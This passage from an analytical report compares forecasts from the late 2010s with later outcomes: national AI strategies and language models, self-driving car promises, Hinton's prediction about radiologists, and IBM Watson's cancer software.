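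The Villani mission was more specific, and more clearly behind current research. It named recurrent networks as the well-known design for language, nine months after the transformer had appeared. It explained that translation software learns from millions of human-translated texts, and so does better from French into Spanish than from Danish into Romanian. This was true of most systems at the time, but Google's researchers had shown in 2016 that one network could translate between two languages without having trained on translations between them. The mission left out these newer results, but it did not predict that the older methods would last. It did recognise that unsupervised learning was central to current research, because labelled data was so expensive. A year earlier, JASON had treated dependence on labelled data as the rule.

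The House of Lords committee gave the best assessment of the uses of language technology. Its report opened with an imagined day in the near future. In it, software picks out the important points in a pile of legal documents, a fake video shows a member of Parliament attacking her party leader, a fraudster's email imitates the writing style of the reader's partner, and a helpful bank employee called Sarah turns out to be a program. The committee wrote that all of this was already in use or would soon be available. Three weeks after publication, Google demonstrated a system that phoned a hair salon and booked an appointment in a convincing human voice.

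Like the White House council before it, the Lords committee foresaw these applications but did not anticipate that one system would perform so many of them. The committee's footnotes attribute them to separate products, such as "lawtech" software for the documents and customer-service chatbots for the bank. A single language model can now summarise the contract, imitate the partner and hold the conversation.

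The German ministries put language under human-machine interaction, next to gestures and images, and wrote "understanding" in quotation marks. They did not describe language models, but they prepared for one consequence of the technology by promising research into detecting automatically generated content. Three months later, OpenAI announced GPT-2 and at first withheld the full model, partly for fear that people would use it to produce misleading text in bulk.

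### Who would build the leading systems

The five documents are most accurate about geography. Villani put the United States and China in the lead, and advised France and Europe against trying to find their place by creating a "European Google". The European Commission estimated private investment in AI in 2016 at €2.4–3.2 billion in Europe, against €6.5–9.7 billion in Asia and €12.1–18.6 billion in North America. It warned that without major efforts the EU risked becoming "a consumer of solutions developed elsewhere". This is largely what happened with language models. The Lords saw that leadership in research had passed from governments and universities to private companies, and worried about the power of the largest. They did not pick out OpenAI, the company that would matter most, which appears in the opening pages of their report only in a footnote, as one of several publishers of a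 study on malicious uses of AI.

The State Council likewise gave companies the main role in choosing technical approaches. *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (Triolo and Goodrich, 2018) pointed out that China's technology giants had invested heavily in AI well before the government set any targets. The State Council also admitted that China lacked major original results in core algorithms and high-end chips. Chips became a serious constraint after October 2022, when the United States restricted exports of the most advanced ones.

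The European documents were less accurate about which resource would be scarce. Villani devoted the first part of the report to data. He thought a handful of very large companies controlled it, and proposed that firms and public bodies pool theirs. The Commission called data "the raw material for AI" and planned a European data space. This focus made sense in medicine or transport, but developers of language models took most of their training text from the public web and needed computing power above all. The German ministries were more accurate when they attributed recent progress in machine learning to exponential growth in hardware and its use to process large volumes of data.

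Villani did give computing some attention. He recognised that the dominant private companies had "virtually unlimited" resources and recommended a supercomputer for AI researchers. France built one, called Jean Zay, and in 2022 an international group of researchers used it to train BLOOM, an openly available language model with 176 billion parameters, about the same size as GPT-3. The grant of computing time was worth roughly €3 million. BLOOM came two years after GPT-3 and did not overtake the commercial models. Villani did not predict language models, but his supercomputer recommendation did more to prepare a country for them than any other recommendation in the five documents.

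Germany and France planned to spend enough on AI to fund a project like GPT-3. Germany planned about €3 billion between 2018 and 2025, and according to European Scientist's *Europe trapped in the artificial intelligence paradox*, France planned €1.5 billion by 2022. Outside estimates put the computing cost of GPT-3's final training run at around $5 million. Staff and failed experiments cost much more, but Germany could still have paid for such a project many times over. Instead it spread its money over new professorships, regional centres and help for small firms, which was a reasonable choice for a government that believed nobody could tell which approach would win. The Lords also advised investing beyond deep learning, in less researched areas of AI. OpenAI, by contrast, bet on scaling up a single method, and Microsoft invested $1 billion in the company in July 2019.

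### China's targets for 2020, 2025 and 2030

The State Council gave more dates than anybody else, and attached a size to the industry at each stage:

| Year | General goal | Core AI industry (RMB) | Related industries (RMB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with the most advanced countries | Over 150 billion | Over 1 trillion |
| 2025 | Major breakthroughs in basic theory; some technologies and applications lead the world | Over 400 billion | Over 5 trillion |
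| 2030 | The world's primary centre of AI innovation | Over 1 trillion | Over 10 trillion |

To meet these figures, the core industry would have to grow by about 22 percent a year from 2020 to 2025, and then by about 20 percent a year. This is close to extrapolating a constant percentage growth rate, but for revenue rather than technical capability. The State Council gave no dates by which a machine should be able to write an essay or prove a theorem, so its economic targets are weak evidence of what it expected of the technology.

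The revenue targets look modest in hindsight. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, put the core AI industry at 508 billion RMB in 2022, well above the goal for 2025. But "core industry" can be defined broadly, and a government has an incentive to use a generous definition when measuring its own success.

It is harder to judge whether China has met its general goals. In 2020 it was strong in speech and image recognition but behind in language, where Huawei and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence did not announce models of GPT-3's size until 2021. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model that came close to OpenAI's o1 and that anyone could download. By then it was at least plausible that China led the world in some technologies. The goal for 2030 is not yet due.

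The European governments set dates mostly for their spending and training plans. The best-known British date of the period was 2021, when ministers wanted driverless cars on the roads. Villani cited a forecast that demand for data storage could exceed the world's production of silicon by 2040, which it is too early to judge.

### Adoption, skills and ethics

The strategies were more accurate on questions other than AI capability. In 2018 the German ministries observed that most small and medium-sized firms had no experience of AI, and they treated the spread of AI through the economy as a separate problem from research. Official statistics support this view, showing that even in 2024, two years after ChatGPT's release, only about one in five German firms with ten or more employees used AI.

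Villani was right that public laboratories would struggle to keep their researchers, and proposed at least doubling early-career salaries. In 2023, three researchers left Google DeepMind and Meta to found Mistral AI, a French company that became Europe's best-known developer of language models. Both American companies had research offices in Paris, so the foreign employers he worried about also helped train the founders of a French competitor. His concern that researchers often could not explain how AI systems reached their results applies even more to language models than to the systems of 2018.

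Some of the other successes were easier. The Lords expected AI to enhance many jobs, destroy many and create many new ones, which would be true at almost any rate of progress. Advice on retraining, fairness and transparency has stayed useful, but it would also have been useful at almost any rate of progress. Like the broad headings of the American research plans, it is weak evidence of expectations for the technology.

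### Later reviews

The German Federal Government (2020) revised its strategy after two years, as it had promised. It raised planned spending from €3 billion to €5 billion, largely in response to the Covid-19 pandemic, and decided to expand its supercomputers. A survey had found that about 6 percent of firms used AI. The main chapters of the update leave out language models, although GPT-3 had appeared six months earlier. This omission is more serious than the one in 2018 because the evidence was public by 2020. The government still intended to treat older symbolic methods and machine learning alike, but it changed its position on creativity, writing that people and AI could collaborate creatively in art and the media.

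The European Commission published a revised plan in April 2021, together with its proposal for the AI Act. Legislators later had to add rules for general-purpose models to the proposal. The European Court of Auditors reported in 2024 that the investment gap between the EU and the United States had more than doubled between 2018 and 2020. In August 2025 China's State Council issued another policy, "AI Plus", which set targets for how widely people and firms should use AI by 2027 and 2030.

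The House of Lords returned to the subject in December 2020 with *No Room for Complacency*, a follow-up report that dealt mainly with coordination inside government, public trust and skills. In February 2024 a different Lords committee published an inquiry into language models, which it expected to bring changes comparable to the invention of the internet. The committee still put most weight on nearer risks, but this time it gave time limits, judging it almost certain that AI would not threaten human existence within three years and highly likely that it would not within ten.

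## Self-driving car predictions, 2015 to 2020

British ministers aimed for driverless cars by 2021, a year that several carmakers had already named. In August 2016 Ford promised to put a car with no steering wheel or pedals on the road within five years, at first as a taxi (Durbin, *Ford says it will have a fully autonomous car by 2021*, 2016). BMW and Volvo were aiming for the same year, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Look ma, no hands*, and nearly three dozen companies were working on the technology. Most such forecasts proved too optimistic, whereas forecasts about language models were usually too pessimistic.

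### The promises and their outcomes

On 21 December 2015 Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, predicted "complete autonomy in approximately two years" (Korosec, 2015, *Elon Musk Says Tesla Vehicles Will Drive Themselves in Two Years*). Musk meant a car that could drive on any road in any conditions, with fewer accidents than a person. He expected regulators to need another year, and five or more in some places.

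Musk's earlier estimates were more cautious. Fifteen months before the interview, he had said five or six years, which pointed to late 2019 or 2020. Electrek (2015) noted that by October 2015 he was saying about three years, and that he described forecasts that keep coming closer as a way to measure acceleration. In this case, each revision made the forecast less accurate. From 2019, Musk often predicted full autonomy within a year, a pattern that fits Platt's law over a very short range.

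The other promises came from companies with quite different plans. Google's self-driving project, which became the separate company Waymo in December 2016, hoped to have a commercial product by 2020. John Zimmer, president of the ride-hailing company Lyft, wrote that autonomous cars would provide most of its rides within five years (Zimmer, in *Lyft Co-Founder*). Fortune (2016) dated the essay to 18 September 2016 and reported its claim that private car ownership would "all but end" in major American cities by 2025. General Motors, which had bought the start-up Cruise in 2016, told investors in November 2017 to expect a large driverless taxi service in 2019.

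| Forecaster | Made | Promise | Due | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | December 2015 | A commercial product | 2020 | Met on a small scale in October 2020 |
| Musk, Tesla | December 2015 | Complete autonomy | About December 2017 | Driverless taxis in a few cities in 2026, but not complete autonomy |
| Musk, Tesla | January 2016 | An empty car that can cross the United States to its owner | About January 2018 | Missed |
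| Ford | August 2016 | Driverless taxis in high volume | 2021 | Abandoned in 2022 |
| Lyft | September 2016 | Most Lyft rides autonomous | September 2021 | Missed |
| Lyft | September 2016 | Private car ownership almost over in major US cities | 2025 | Missed |
| General Motors | November 2017 | A driverless taxi service in dense cities | 2019 | Paid rides in San Francisco from June 2022; funding ended in December 2024 |
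| British government | November 2017 | Driverless cars on the roads | 2021 | London's first service still has a driver at the wheel |
| Waymo | March 2018 | Enough cars for about a million trips a day | About 2022 | About 57,000 trips a day in February 2026 |
| Musk, Tesla | April 2019 | Over a million robotaxis | 2020 | About 1,300 |

Tesla and Ford both referred to "level 4", but on different scales. Musk used the US road safety agency's scale, on which level 4 was the highest level and meant that a car could complete a whole trip without human help. Ford's press release, which Electrek (2016) reproduced, used the scale from the engineers' association SAE. An SAE level 4 car drives without human help, but only under certain conditions, such as within one city. A taxi service in a single city could therefore have met much of Ford's promise, though not Musk's.

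The British case is closer to a wish than a forecast. Philip Hammond, the chancellor, told the BBC on 19 November 2017 that having driverless cars by 2021 was an objective, according to Road Safety GB's *Government confirms driverless cars to be tested on UK roads in 2018* (2017). The Budget paper three days later said that the government "wants to see" them. Out-Law News' *Budget 2017* interpreted this as meaning tests without a safety operator. On that reading the delay was short, because the company Oxbotica ran a vehicle with nobody aboard on publicly accessible roads in Oxford in May 2022.

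A public service has taken much longer. Britain opened a legal route to driverless taxis in May 2026, but no operator had used it by September (Popa, *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, 2026). Uber and the British company Wayve began carrying passengers in London on 3 September under older licensing rules, which require a human driver. The trial involves up to 15 cars, according to Nordqvist's *Uber and Wayve begin supervised autonomous rides in London* (2026).

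### Rare situations

In October 2015, two months before Musk's forecast, Google sent Steve Mahan, who is legally blind, alone through Austin in a car without a steering wheel. The ride showed that a car could drive itself on a chosen route in good conditions. In the interview with Korosec, Musk said that demonstrations were easy and production software was hard, and he spoke of "8 billion corner cases", meaning unusual driving situations. He correctly identified the main obstacle but allowed only two years to overcome it.

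Each kind of unusual traffic situation is rare, but there are so many kinds that a fleet of taxis encounters one every day. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road. Federal investigators found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and restarted its prediction of her path each time the classification changed. Uber's engineers had not designed the software to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The safety driver, whose job was to catch such errors, was looking at a phone.

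### How many miles it takes to demonstrate safety

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, RAND, April 2016) calculates how much driving it would take to demonstrate that a self-driving car is safer than a human driver, assuming that it is. The amount is enormous because road deaths are so rare per mile.

If *R* is the probability of driving one mile without a fatality, the probability of driving *n* such miles in a row is *R*ⁿ. To be confident to degree *C* that the cars are at least as reliable as *R*, a company needs

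*C* = 1 − *R*ⁿ, and therefore *n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(*R*).

American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so *R* = 1 − 0.0000000109. For 95 percent confidence,

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(0.9999999891) ≈ 2.996 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles.

Cars as deadly as human drivers would have only a 5 percent chance of driving about 275 million miles without killing anyone. A fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would need 12.5 years to drive that far. Google's cars drove about 1.3 million miles from 2009 to 2015.

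Driving the 275 million miles would also show only that the cars are no worse than human drivers. Kalra and Paddock calculated that if the cars were 20 percent safer, a company would need to drive about 5 billion miles for a 50 percent chance of demonstrating it, and 11 billion for an 80 percent chance. They concluded that developers could not prove safety through test driving before putting cars on sale.

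Waymo had logged 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026 and was adding 3.9 million a week, according to Lambert (2026), in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*, so it must have passed 275 million in July. Two fatal crashes involved its cars over that distance. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. That September, a motorcyclist in Tempe ran into the back of a Waymo and died. The RAND calculation counts deaths regardless of fault, so these two raise the required distance to about 578 million miles. Waymo would reach that around the end of 2027 at its 2026 pace if there were no more deaths.

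Less serious harm is more common, so it can be measured over fewer miles. By the RAND method, detecting a 20 percent improvement in reported injuries takes about 161 million miles, and Waymo's *From the road* (2026) covers 220 million. Compared with human drivers in the same areas, Waymo's cars had 82 percent fewer crashes with any reported injury and 94 percent fewer with a serious or fatal one. Quartz (2026) relays the reservations that the cars keep to city roads mapped in advance and that the worst crashes are too few for a firm comparison. Even so, the evidence is far better than in July 2024, when Brookings (2024) called the safety advantages of self-driving cars aspirational.

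### The last small share of failures

American drivers have about one reported crash per 526,000 miles and one death per 92 million. A car that drives 9,999 of every 10,000 miles without trouble sounds nearly finished, but it would have to become some fifty times more reliable to match the human crash rate if each failure would have caused a crash, and about nine thousand times more reliable to match the death rate if each would have caused a death.

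California required companies testing self-driving cars to report how often a safety driver took over from the software because something had gone wrong. For Google's cars this happened about every 1,200 miles in the first report, which ran to November 2015, and about every 5,100 miles in the second. Extrapolating that fourfold yearly gain would have put the cars at the human crash rate early in 2020, close to what the industry was promising. But the figure was only about 5,600 miles for 2017 and about 30,000 for 2020. The measure is rough, since companies decided for themselves which interventions to count and many of the problems would not have caused a crash. Still, it is a fair example of how an exponential extrapolation from two points can mislead as badly as a no-change forecast.

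Waymo's cars still fail sometimes, and the company pays remote staff to help them. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that these staff helped stopped cars in California about four times per 100 rides in the third quarter of 2026. The number of these interventions rises with the miles driven, including miles without a passenger, which made up 47.9 percent of the total that quarter. A driverless taxi saves the driver's wage but still has costs that the early forecasts rarely mentioned.

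### Regulation and public trust

In September 2016 the US Department of Transportation tried to help the industry by publishing the *Federal Automated Vehicles Policy*, its first full guidance on self-driving cars. The department adopted the SAE scale, asked developers for a voluntary safety assessment covering 15 areas, from crash protection to cybersecurity, and offered states a model for their own laws. It also considered whether Congress should give it new powers, such as approving vehicles before they went on sale. The policy gave no date for the arrival of self-driving cars. A year later the Trump administration replaced it with shorter guidance that was still voluntary.

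Regulation explains less of the delay than developers sometimes suggested or than JASON claimed in its January 2017 summary. Arizona had welcomed driverless cars since 2015 and imposed few rules. Waymo still opened its taxi service there in December 2018 with employees behind the wheel, and took until October 2020 to offer the general public rides without them. The law mattered more in Britain, where Parliament did not create a framework for driverless cars until 2024.

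Accidents could undo years of work. After Herzberg's death, Uber stopped testing on public roads for nine months. The motoring organisation AAA found that the share of US drivers afraid to ride in a self-driving car rose from 63 percent in late 2017 to 73 percent the next spring. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her and then dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over. California suspended Cruise's permits within weeks. Cruise later admitted giving federal investigators a false report, so it lost regulators' trust through its own conduct as well as its software's failure.

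### Driverless services in late 2026

Waymo was serving 15 American cities by the end of October 2026, up from six metropolitan areas in February, and listed 15 more as next, according to Hong (2026) in *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*. It gave 15 million rides in 2025 and more than 400,000 a week by February 2026. In California, it reached about 357,000 a week in September. Hubbard reports that rides there fell 3 percent between the second and third quarters, after Waymo kept its cars off freeways for more than two months.

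Tesla is far behind its 2015 forecast. It began carrying passengers in June 2025 in 10 to 12 cars, each with a human supervisor. According to James (2026), in *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*, its fleet passed a million unsupervised miles only around the start of September 2026 and drove 558,000 in its best week to mid-October, a seventh of Waymo's weekly average. The fleet had more than 1,300 cars in early December, according to Kothari in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*. The pay package that shareholders approved for Musk in November 2025 includes a target of a million robotaxis, the number he had promised for 2020.

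China has services on a similar scale. Baidu reported 250,000 driverless rides a week in October 2025.

### Wrong about whether, or only about when

The forecasters were mostly wrong about when the technology itself would arrive. Members of the public could first pay for a ride with nobody at the wheel in October 2020, which was on time for Google and almost three years late for Musk, on the most generous reading of his promise. General Motors expected driverless services in several large cities in 2019, and Ford expected them in 2021. They arrived three to five years late, in about 2024, when Waymo had opened to everyone in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles. The car Musk promised, which could drive itself anywhere, is already nine years late.

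Some of the companies' promises have failed outright. Ford and General Motors have both given up the services they described, although a competitor now runs something very similar.

Lyft's forecasts about society have been the least accurate. In slides for prospective partners, Lyft predicted a billion electric autonomous rides a year by 2025, and Waymo provided 1.5 percent of that number in 2025. At 3.9 million miles a week, Waymo accounts for about one in every 15,000 miles Americans drive. Most households in Los Angeles, one of its largest markets, still own a car. Nothing in the record so far suggests that cheap driverless taxis would persuade them to give it up, so the forecast may have been wrong about whether this would happen, as well as when.

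### What the failure cost

By 2022 the industry had spent about $100 billion on self-driving technology, according to an estimate by the consultants McKinsey. A good part of it bought nothing that survives:

- **General Motors** spent more than $10 billion on Cruise before it stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.
- **Ford** wrote off $2.7 billion in October 2022, when it and Volkswagen closed Argo AI, a joint venture with about 2,000 employees.
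- **Apple** reportedly spent over $10 billion in a decade on a car it cancelled in February 2024.
- **Uber** handed its self-driving unit to the start-up Aurora in December 2020 and invested $400 million in the buyer as part of the deal.
- **Lyft** sold its unit to a Toyota subsidiary in 2021 for $550 million.

In October 2016 Tesla began selling a "Full Self-Driving" option, whose price peaked at $15,000, and told buyers that their cars already had all the hardware they needed. In January 2025 Musk conceded that many of those cars would need a new computer.

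The attention that officials gave to self-driving cars is harder to measure. In January 2016 the Obama administration proposed spending $4 billion over ten years on tests of automated vehicles, but Congress did not fund the plan. That December, White House economists estimated that the technology could threaten or substantially change 2.2 to 3.1 million American driving jobs. In 2017 the House of Representatives passed a bill to let each manufacturer put up to 100,000 vehicles a year on the road without meeting every existing safety standard, up from 2,500, but the Senate never voted on its own version. Officials spent several years preparing for a change in road transport that had barely begun, and gave little attention to language models.

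Not all of the $100 billion the industry had spent by 2022 is lost. Investors valued Waymo at $126 billion in February 2026, though that value is unrealized and the business still loses money. Alphabet's division for newer ventures, of which Waymo is the largest, lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026 on revenue of $372 million. General Motors and Ford lost money on their early optimism and left before the service they had forecast began to grow. Waymo's rides more than tripled in the year after General Motors gave up on Cruise.

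## Predictions about radiologists and IBM Watson

Forecasters in the 2010s also expected too much too soon from AI in medicine. Geoffrey Hinton, who later shared a Nobel Prize for research on neural networks, predicted in 2016 that software would soon outperform radiologists at interpreting medical images. Software has since become good at parts of this work, but hospitals employ more radiologists than before. IBM began promising in 2011 that Watson, its quiz-playing system, would help doctors treat cancer, but Watson never became good enough at the medical work IBM sold it for.

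### Hinton's forecast

Hinton spoke on 27 October 2016 in Toronto, on a panel at a conference organised by Creative Destruction Lab, a programme for science-based start-ups. He said, "People should stop training radiologists now," and called it "completely obvious" that "within five years deep learning is going to do better than radiologists". He then added, "It might be 10 years, but we've got plenty of radiologists already," a remark that The New Republic quotes but later accounts often leave out.

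Hinton's prediction was a considered view, since he repeated both time frames to Mukherjee (2017), in *AI versus MD*. Ziad Obermeyer and Ezekiel Emanuel had made a similar forecast a month before the conference, writing in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that machine learning would displace much of the work of radiologists. Unlike many forecasts about general AI, Hinton's can now be scored in full, because even the ten-year deadline passed in October 2026.

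The economist Joshua Gans was in the audience and recalls that nobody on stage objected. Gans distinguishes Hinton's prediction that AI would take over the diagnostic task from his advice to stop training radiologists. The prediction was within Hinton's expertise, but the advice also depended on what else radiologists do, who pays them and how many scans doctors order.

### The profession since 2016

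American hospitals are short of radiologists. The figures in the table come from *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (Mousa), and *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon* (Lohr, 2025).

| Measure, United States | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Active radiologists | Up about 10 percent in ten years | Quiroz-Gutierrez |
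| Job postings, May 2026 | 7,469, of which 1,470 had been open for more than 60 days | Quiroz-Gutierrez |
| Trainee posts, 2025 | 1,208, a record and 4 percent more than in 2024 | Mousa |
| Average pay, 2025 | $520,000, up 48 percent since 2015 | Mousa |
| Radiologists at the Mayo Clinic, 2025 | More than 400, up 55 percent since 2016 | Lohr |

Consumer prices rose by roughly 35 percent over the same decade, so radiologists' pay rose by only about a tenth in real terms. Quiroz-Gutierrez gives a higher average for 2025, $571,000, from a survey by the medical website Medscape. The Mayo Clinic, a large and wealthy hospital group, has grown much faster than the profession.

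Hospitals also lack the technologists who operate the scanners. Jones (2026) reports in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* that the San Francisco Bay Area has about 600 fewer technologists than a labour market of its size would normally have. Jones helps to run training for such jobs, and so has an interest in the shortage.

The American College of Radiology expects the supply of radiologists to grow by 26 percent over 30 years, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner's prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*. That is about 0.8 percent a year, slightly below the pace of the past decade. The college is predicting that growth will continue at close to its recent rate, over a much longer period than Hinton's forecast covered.

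Hospitals kept training radiologists despite Hinton's advice, but some students may have avoided the field. The New Republic's writer, a trainee doctor, knows a few people who chose other careers because of such predictions. Radiologists train for five or six years after medical school, so a hospital that had stopped training them in 2016 would have started to be short of new specialists in about 2022.

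### How well the software reads scans

Hinton's prediction was more accurate about image analysis. In 2017, a year after he made it, researchers released CheXNet, a network trained on more than 100,000 chest X-rays. Mousa reports that it detected pneumonia more accurately than a panel of radiologists. By May 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved more than 1,000 medical applications of AI. According to Lohr, about three-quarters of them were in radiology.

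That count is a poor measure of ability. Mousa explains that the maker of a tool that assists a doctor only has to show that the tool performs as well as those already on the market. Most tools look for a single finding in one type of image, such as nodules in a chest scan. About 60 percent deal with stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer, which together account for a minority of scans. A radiologist would have to switch between dozens of programs to cover an ordinary day's work, and would have to know which question to put to each. Broader systems have begun to appear. In September 2026 the journal *Science* published work on a general-purpose imaging system from the Chinese company Alibaba, according to 新浪网's *诺奖得主Hinton预言十年后 阿里通用医疗影像AI登Science正刊* (2026).

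Accuracy also falls when a tool is used outside the hospital where its developers built it, by as much as 20 percentage points in the research Mousa reviews. Among tools from 2024 whose makers disclosed the number of test sites, 38 percent had been tested on data from only one hospital. John Zech and colleagues demonstrated one cause of this drop in accuracy in 2018. Their network could identify almost perfectly which hospital an X-ray came from. Pneumonia was far more common in one hospital's images than in another's, so the network could score well partly by recognising the hospital, which would not help it at other hospitals.

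When Hinton's first deadline arrived, researchers in Britain gave an AI system part of the exam that radiologists there must pass. *Can artificial intelligence pass the Fellowship of the Royal College of Radiologists* explains that candidates have 35 minutes to interpret 30 X-rays and must get at least 27 right. The system passed two of ten mock papers, even though the researchers left out the images it could not interpret. Recently qualified radiologists did only somewhat better, passing four on average.

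Doctors may also read scans less accurately with a computer's help than without it. The FDA approved early detection software for mammograms in 1998, and by 2010 American clinics were using it on about 74 percent of them. Mousa describes a study of 430,000 mammograms from 43 clinics. At the seven that adopted the software, doctors performed 20 percent more biopsies but found no more cancers. In a 2004 experiment, specialists who saw the software's prompts identified barely half of the cancers, while a group reading the same films without prompts identified 68 percent. The gap was widest where the software had missed the cancer, apparently because doctors were reassured by the absence of a prompt. Knowable Magazine reports that wrong predictions from newer AI tools also sharply reduced the accuracy of even experienced readers.

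MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial of about 106,000 women, provides good evidence on the other side. Radiologists with AI support found 29 percent more breast cancers than pairs of radiologists working without it, and their reading workload was 44 percent lower. The trial took place in routine screening, so the "laboratory only" objection does not apply. But radiologists still looked at every mammogram, and screening for one disease is the kind of narrow, repetitive task that suits the software best.

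Hinton's prediction about the task was partly right by October 2026. Software can match or beat a radiologist on some findings, but the tools in routine use do not yet cover the full range of scans that a radiologist reads.

### Why the job outlasted the task

Even excellent software would have replaced fewer radiologists than Hinton expected, because reading scans is only part of the job. According to Mousa, researchers who followed staff radiologists at three hospitals in 2012 found that the radiologists spent 36 percent of their time interpreting images. They spent the rest supervising scans, advising other doctors, teaching, and checking which scan a patient needed.

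A short calculation shows how much this matters. If a radiologist spends a share *s* of the day on reading, and software makes reading *k* times as fast, the number of scans the radiologist can handle is multiplied by

1 / (1 − *s* + *s*/*k*).

If radiologists spend 36 percent of their time reading images (*s* = 0.36), doubling their reading speed raises output by only 22 percent. If reading took no time, output would rise by 56 percent. Demand can absorb gains of that size. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that caseloads grew by 25 percent between 2018 and early 2025, and Mousa reports that imaging per insured American grew by 60 percent between 2000 and 2008.

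The result depends heavily on *s*. Some radiologists work remotely and read scans for most of a shift. One doctor whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed used to read 150 to 200 studies a night. If a radiologist spends 90 percent of the time reading, software that doubled reading speed would raise output by 82 percent. Such jobs are much more exposed than the average suggests.

Demand for scans also grows because they get faster and cheaper. When hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s, a hospital in Vancouver found that its radiologists became 27 percent more productive with ordinary X-rays and 98 percent more productive with CT scans. No radiologists lost their jobs. Doctors had waited about three days for an X-ray report, and when the wait halved, they ordered more scans. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, in which a gain in efficiency lowers the cost of something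 so much that people use more of it. Scanners also improved in those years, so faster reading explains only part of the increase.

*The Effect of AI on the Radiologist Workforce* models the job task by task and concludes that radiologists are unlikely to lose jobs to AI within five years, because growth in imaging will probably offset the gains in productivity. It predicts that the detection tools now on the market will save little work, and that software that drafts reports will save more.

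Diagnostic errors account for about a third of malpractice payouts in the United States. Insurers fear that a single faulty program could harm many patients at once, and Mousa quotes contracts that cover only readings a licensed physician has reviewed. A hospital can hardly let software sign reports without insurance. A few makers accept liability themselves. IDx-DR, for example, checks photographs of the eye for diabetic damage without a doctor. Its maker compensates clinics for the program's errors, but only for adult patients with good-quality images and no earlier diagnosis of the eye disease.

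Medicare and Medicaid, the main US public health insurance programmes, pay for a radiology study only if a licensed physician does the final reading. A hospital that used software alone would therefore lose the fee, although it would save a radiologist's salary.

Observers disagree about how much these rules matter. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, believes that AI could already replace a great many radiologists. AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn't remove risk* argues that AI is not ready to do so on any meaningful scale. If Katz is right, regulation is preserving some jobs that AI could do. Most workers in other occupations have no law requiring their signature, so the survival of radiologists offers them little of the reassurance that Gans sees in it.

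In a 2025 email to Lohr, Hinton conceded that he had spoken too broadly and explained that he had meant only image analysis. That is a fair reading of "do better than radiologists", but his advice to stop training them makes sense only if software replaces the whole job. He considered himself wrong about the timing but right about the direction, and he now expects that within a few years a radiologist and an AI system together will interpret most medical images. John Mongan, a radiologist and AI specialist interviewed in Penn Gazette's *Premature Autopsy*, thinks that the forecasters "understood computer vision but didn't really understand radiology".

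### Watson in the cancer clinic

The day after Watson's *Jeopardy!* victory aired in February 2011, IBM said it expected medical products based on the system within 18 to 24 months. In March 2012, IBM and Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital in New York, agreed to develop software that would analyse medical literature and help doctors choose treatments.

The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston began its own project with IBM in the same year and announced it in October 2013. The system, called the Oncology Expert Advisor, was meant to interpret patients' records together with published research and help doctors recommend treatments, starting with leukaemia. The Texas Tribune (2013) reported that the project was part of the hospital's Moon Shots Program, which aimed to dramatically reduce deaths from eight types of cancer. *IBM Watson Joins MD Anderson in Cancer Fight* (TMC, 2014),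 an article from a news service for Houston's hospitals, compared the project with the first moon landing and described it as changing "the very foundation of cancer care".

The Advisor never reached routine use. University auditors found that MD Anderson had spent about $62 million on it. According to CIO, a magazine for technology managers, almost $40 million of this went to IBM and over $21 million to the consultants PwC, nearly all of it without the approval of the university's board. *IBM Watson Lost MD Anderson, but Has Plenty of Momentum* reports that IBM ended its support on 1 September 2016. By then the hospital had switched to a new patient records system, and nobody had connected the Advisor to it. Open Minds' *University Of Texas Ends Cancer Collaboration Project With IBM* notes that the Advisor therefore could not use current patient data. The audit became public in January 2017,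 the same month that JASON praised Watson's record in question answering.

The audit is weaker evidence against the technology than its reputation suggests. Becker's Hospital Review's *4 reasons MD Anderson put IBM Watson on hold* reports that the auditors examined management and purchasing, but not whether the software gave good advice. IBM called the pilot a success. A working system could also have failed because it was not linked to the patient records.

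Watson for Oncology, which IBM developed with Memorial Sloan Kettering, provides better evidence because hospitals used it. More than 50 hospitals on five continents signed agreements, according to reporting quoted by Best Practice AI. A doctor entered a patient's details and received a list of treatments, each with supporting articles but no explanation of why it suited that patient.

In July 2018 Casey Ross and Ike Swetlitz of the health news site STAT reported on internal IBM slides from 2017 that described multiple examples of "unsafe and incorrect" recommendations. In one, a lung cancer patient was already bleeding severely, and the software suggested a drug that can cause serious bleeding. The patient was invented, and STAT found no sign that the software had harmed a real one. The software was also trained on small sets of invented patients. Specialists at Memorial Sloan Kettering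 had made up these cases and chosen the treatments, so the software largely reproduced the preferences of a few doctors at one hospital.

Doctors elsewhere agreed with the software's advice at widely varying rates. A panel of specialists at a hospital in Bengaluru, India, agreed with it in 93 percent of breast cancer cases, while a South Korean study of colon cancer found 49 percent agreement. Even 93 percent agreement shows only that the software could repeat decisions the doctors would have made anyway.

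In January 2022 IBM agreed to sell the data and analytics business of Watson Health to the investment firm Francisco Partners, reportedly for more than $1 billion. IBM had spent about $4 billion buying health-data companies.

### Why success at a quiz did not carry over

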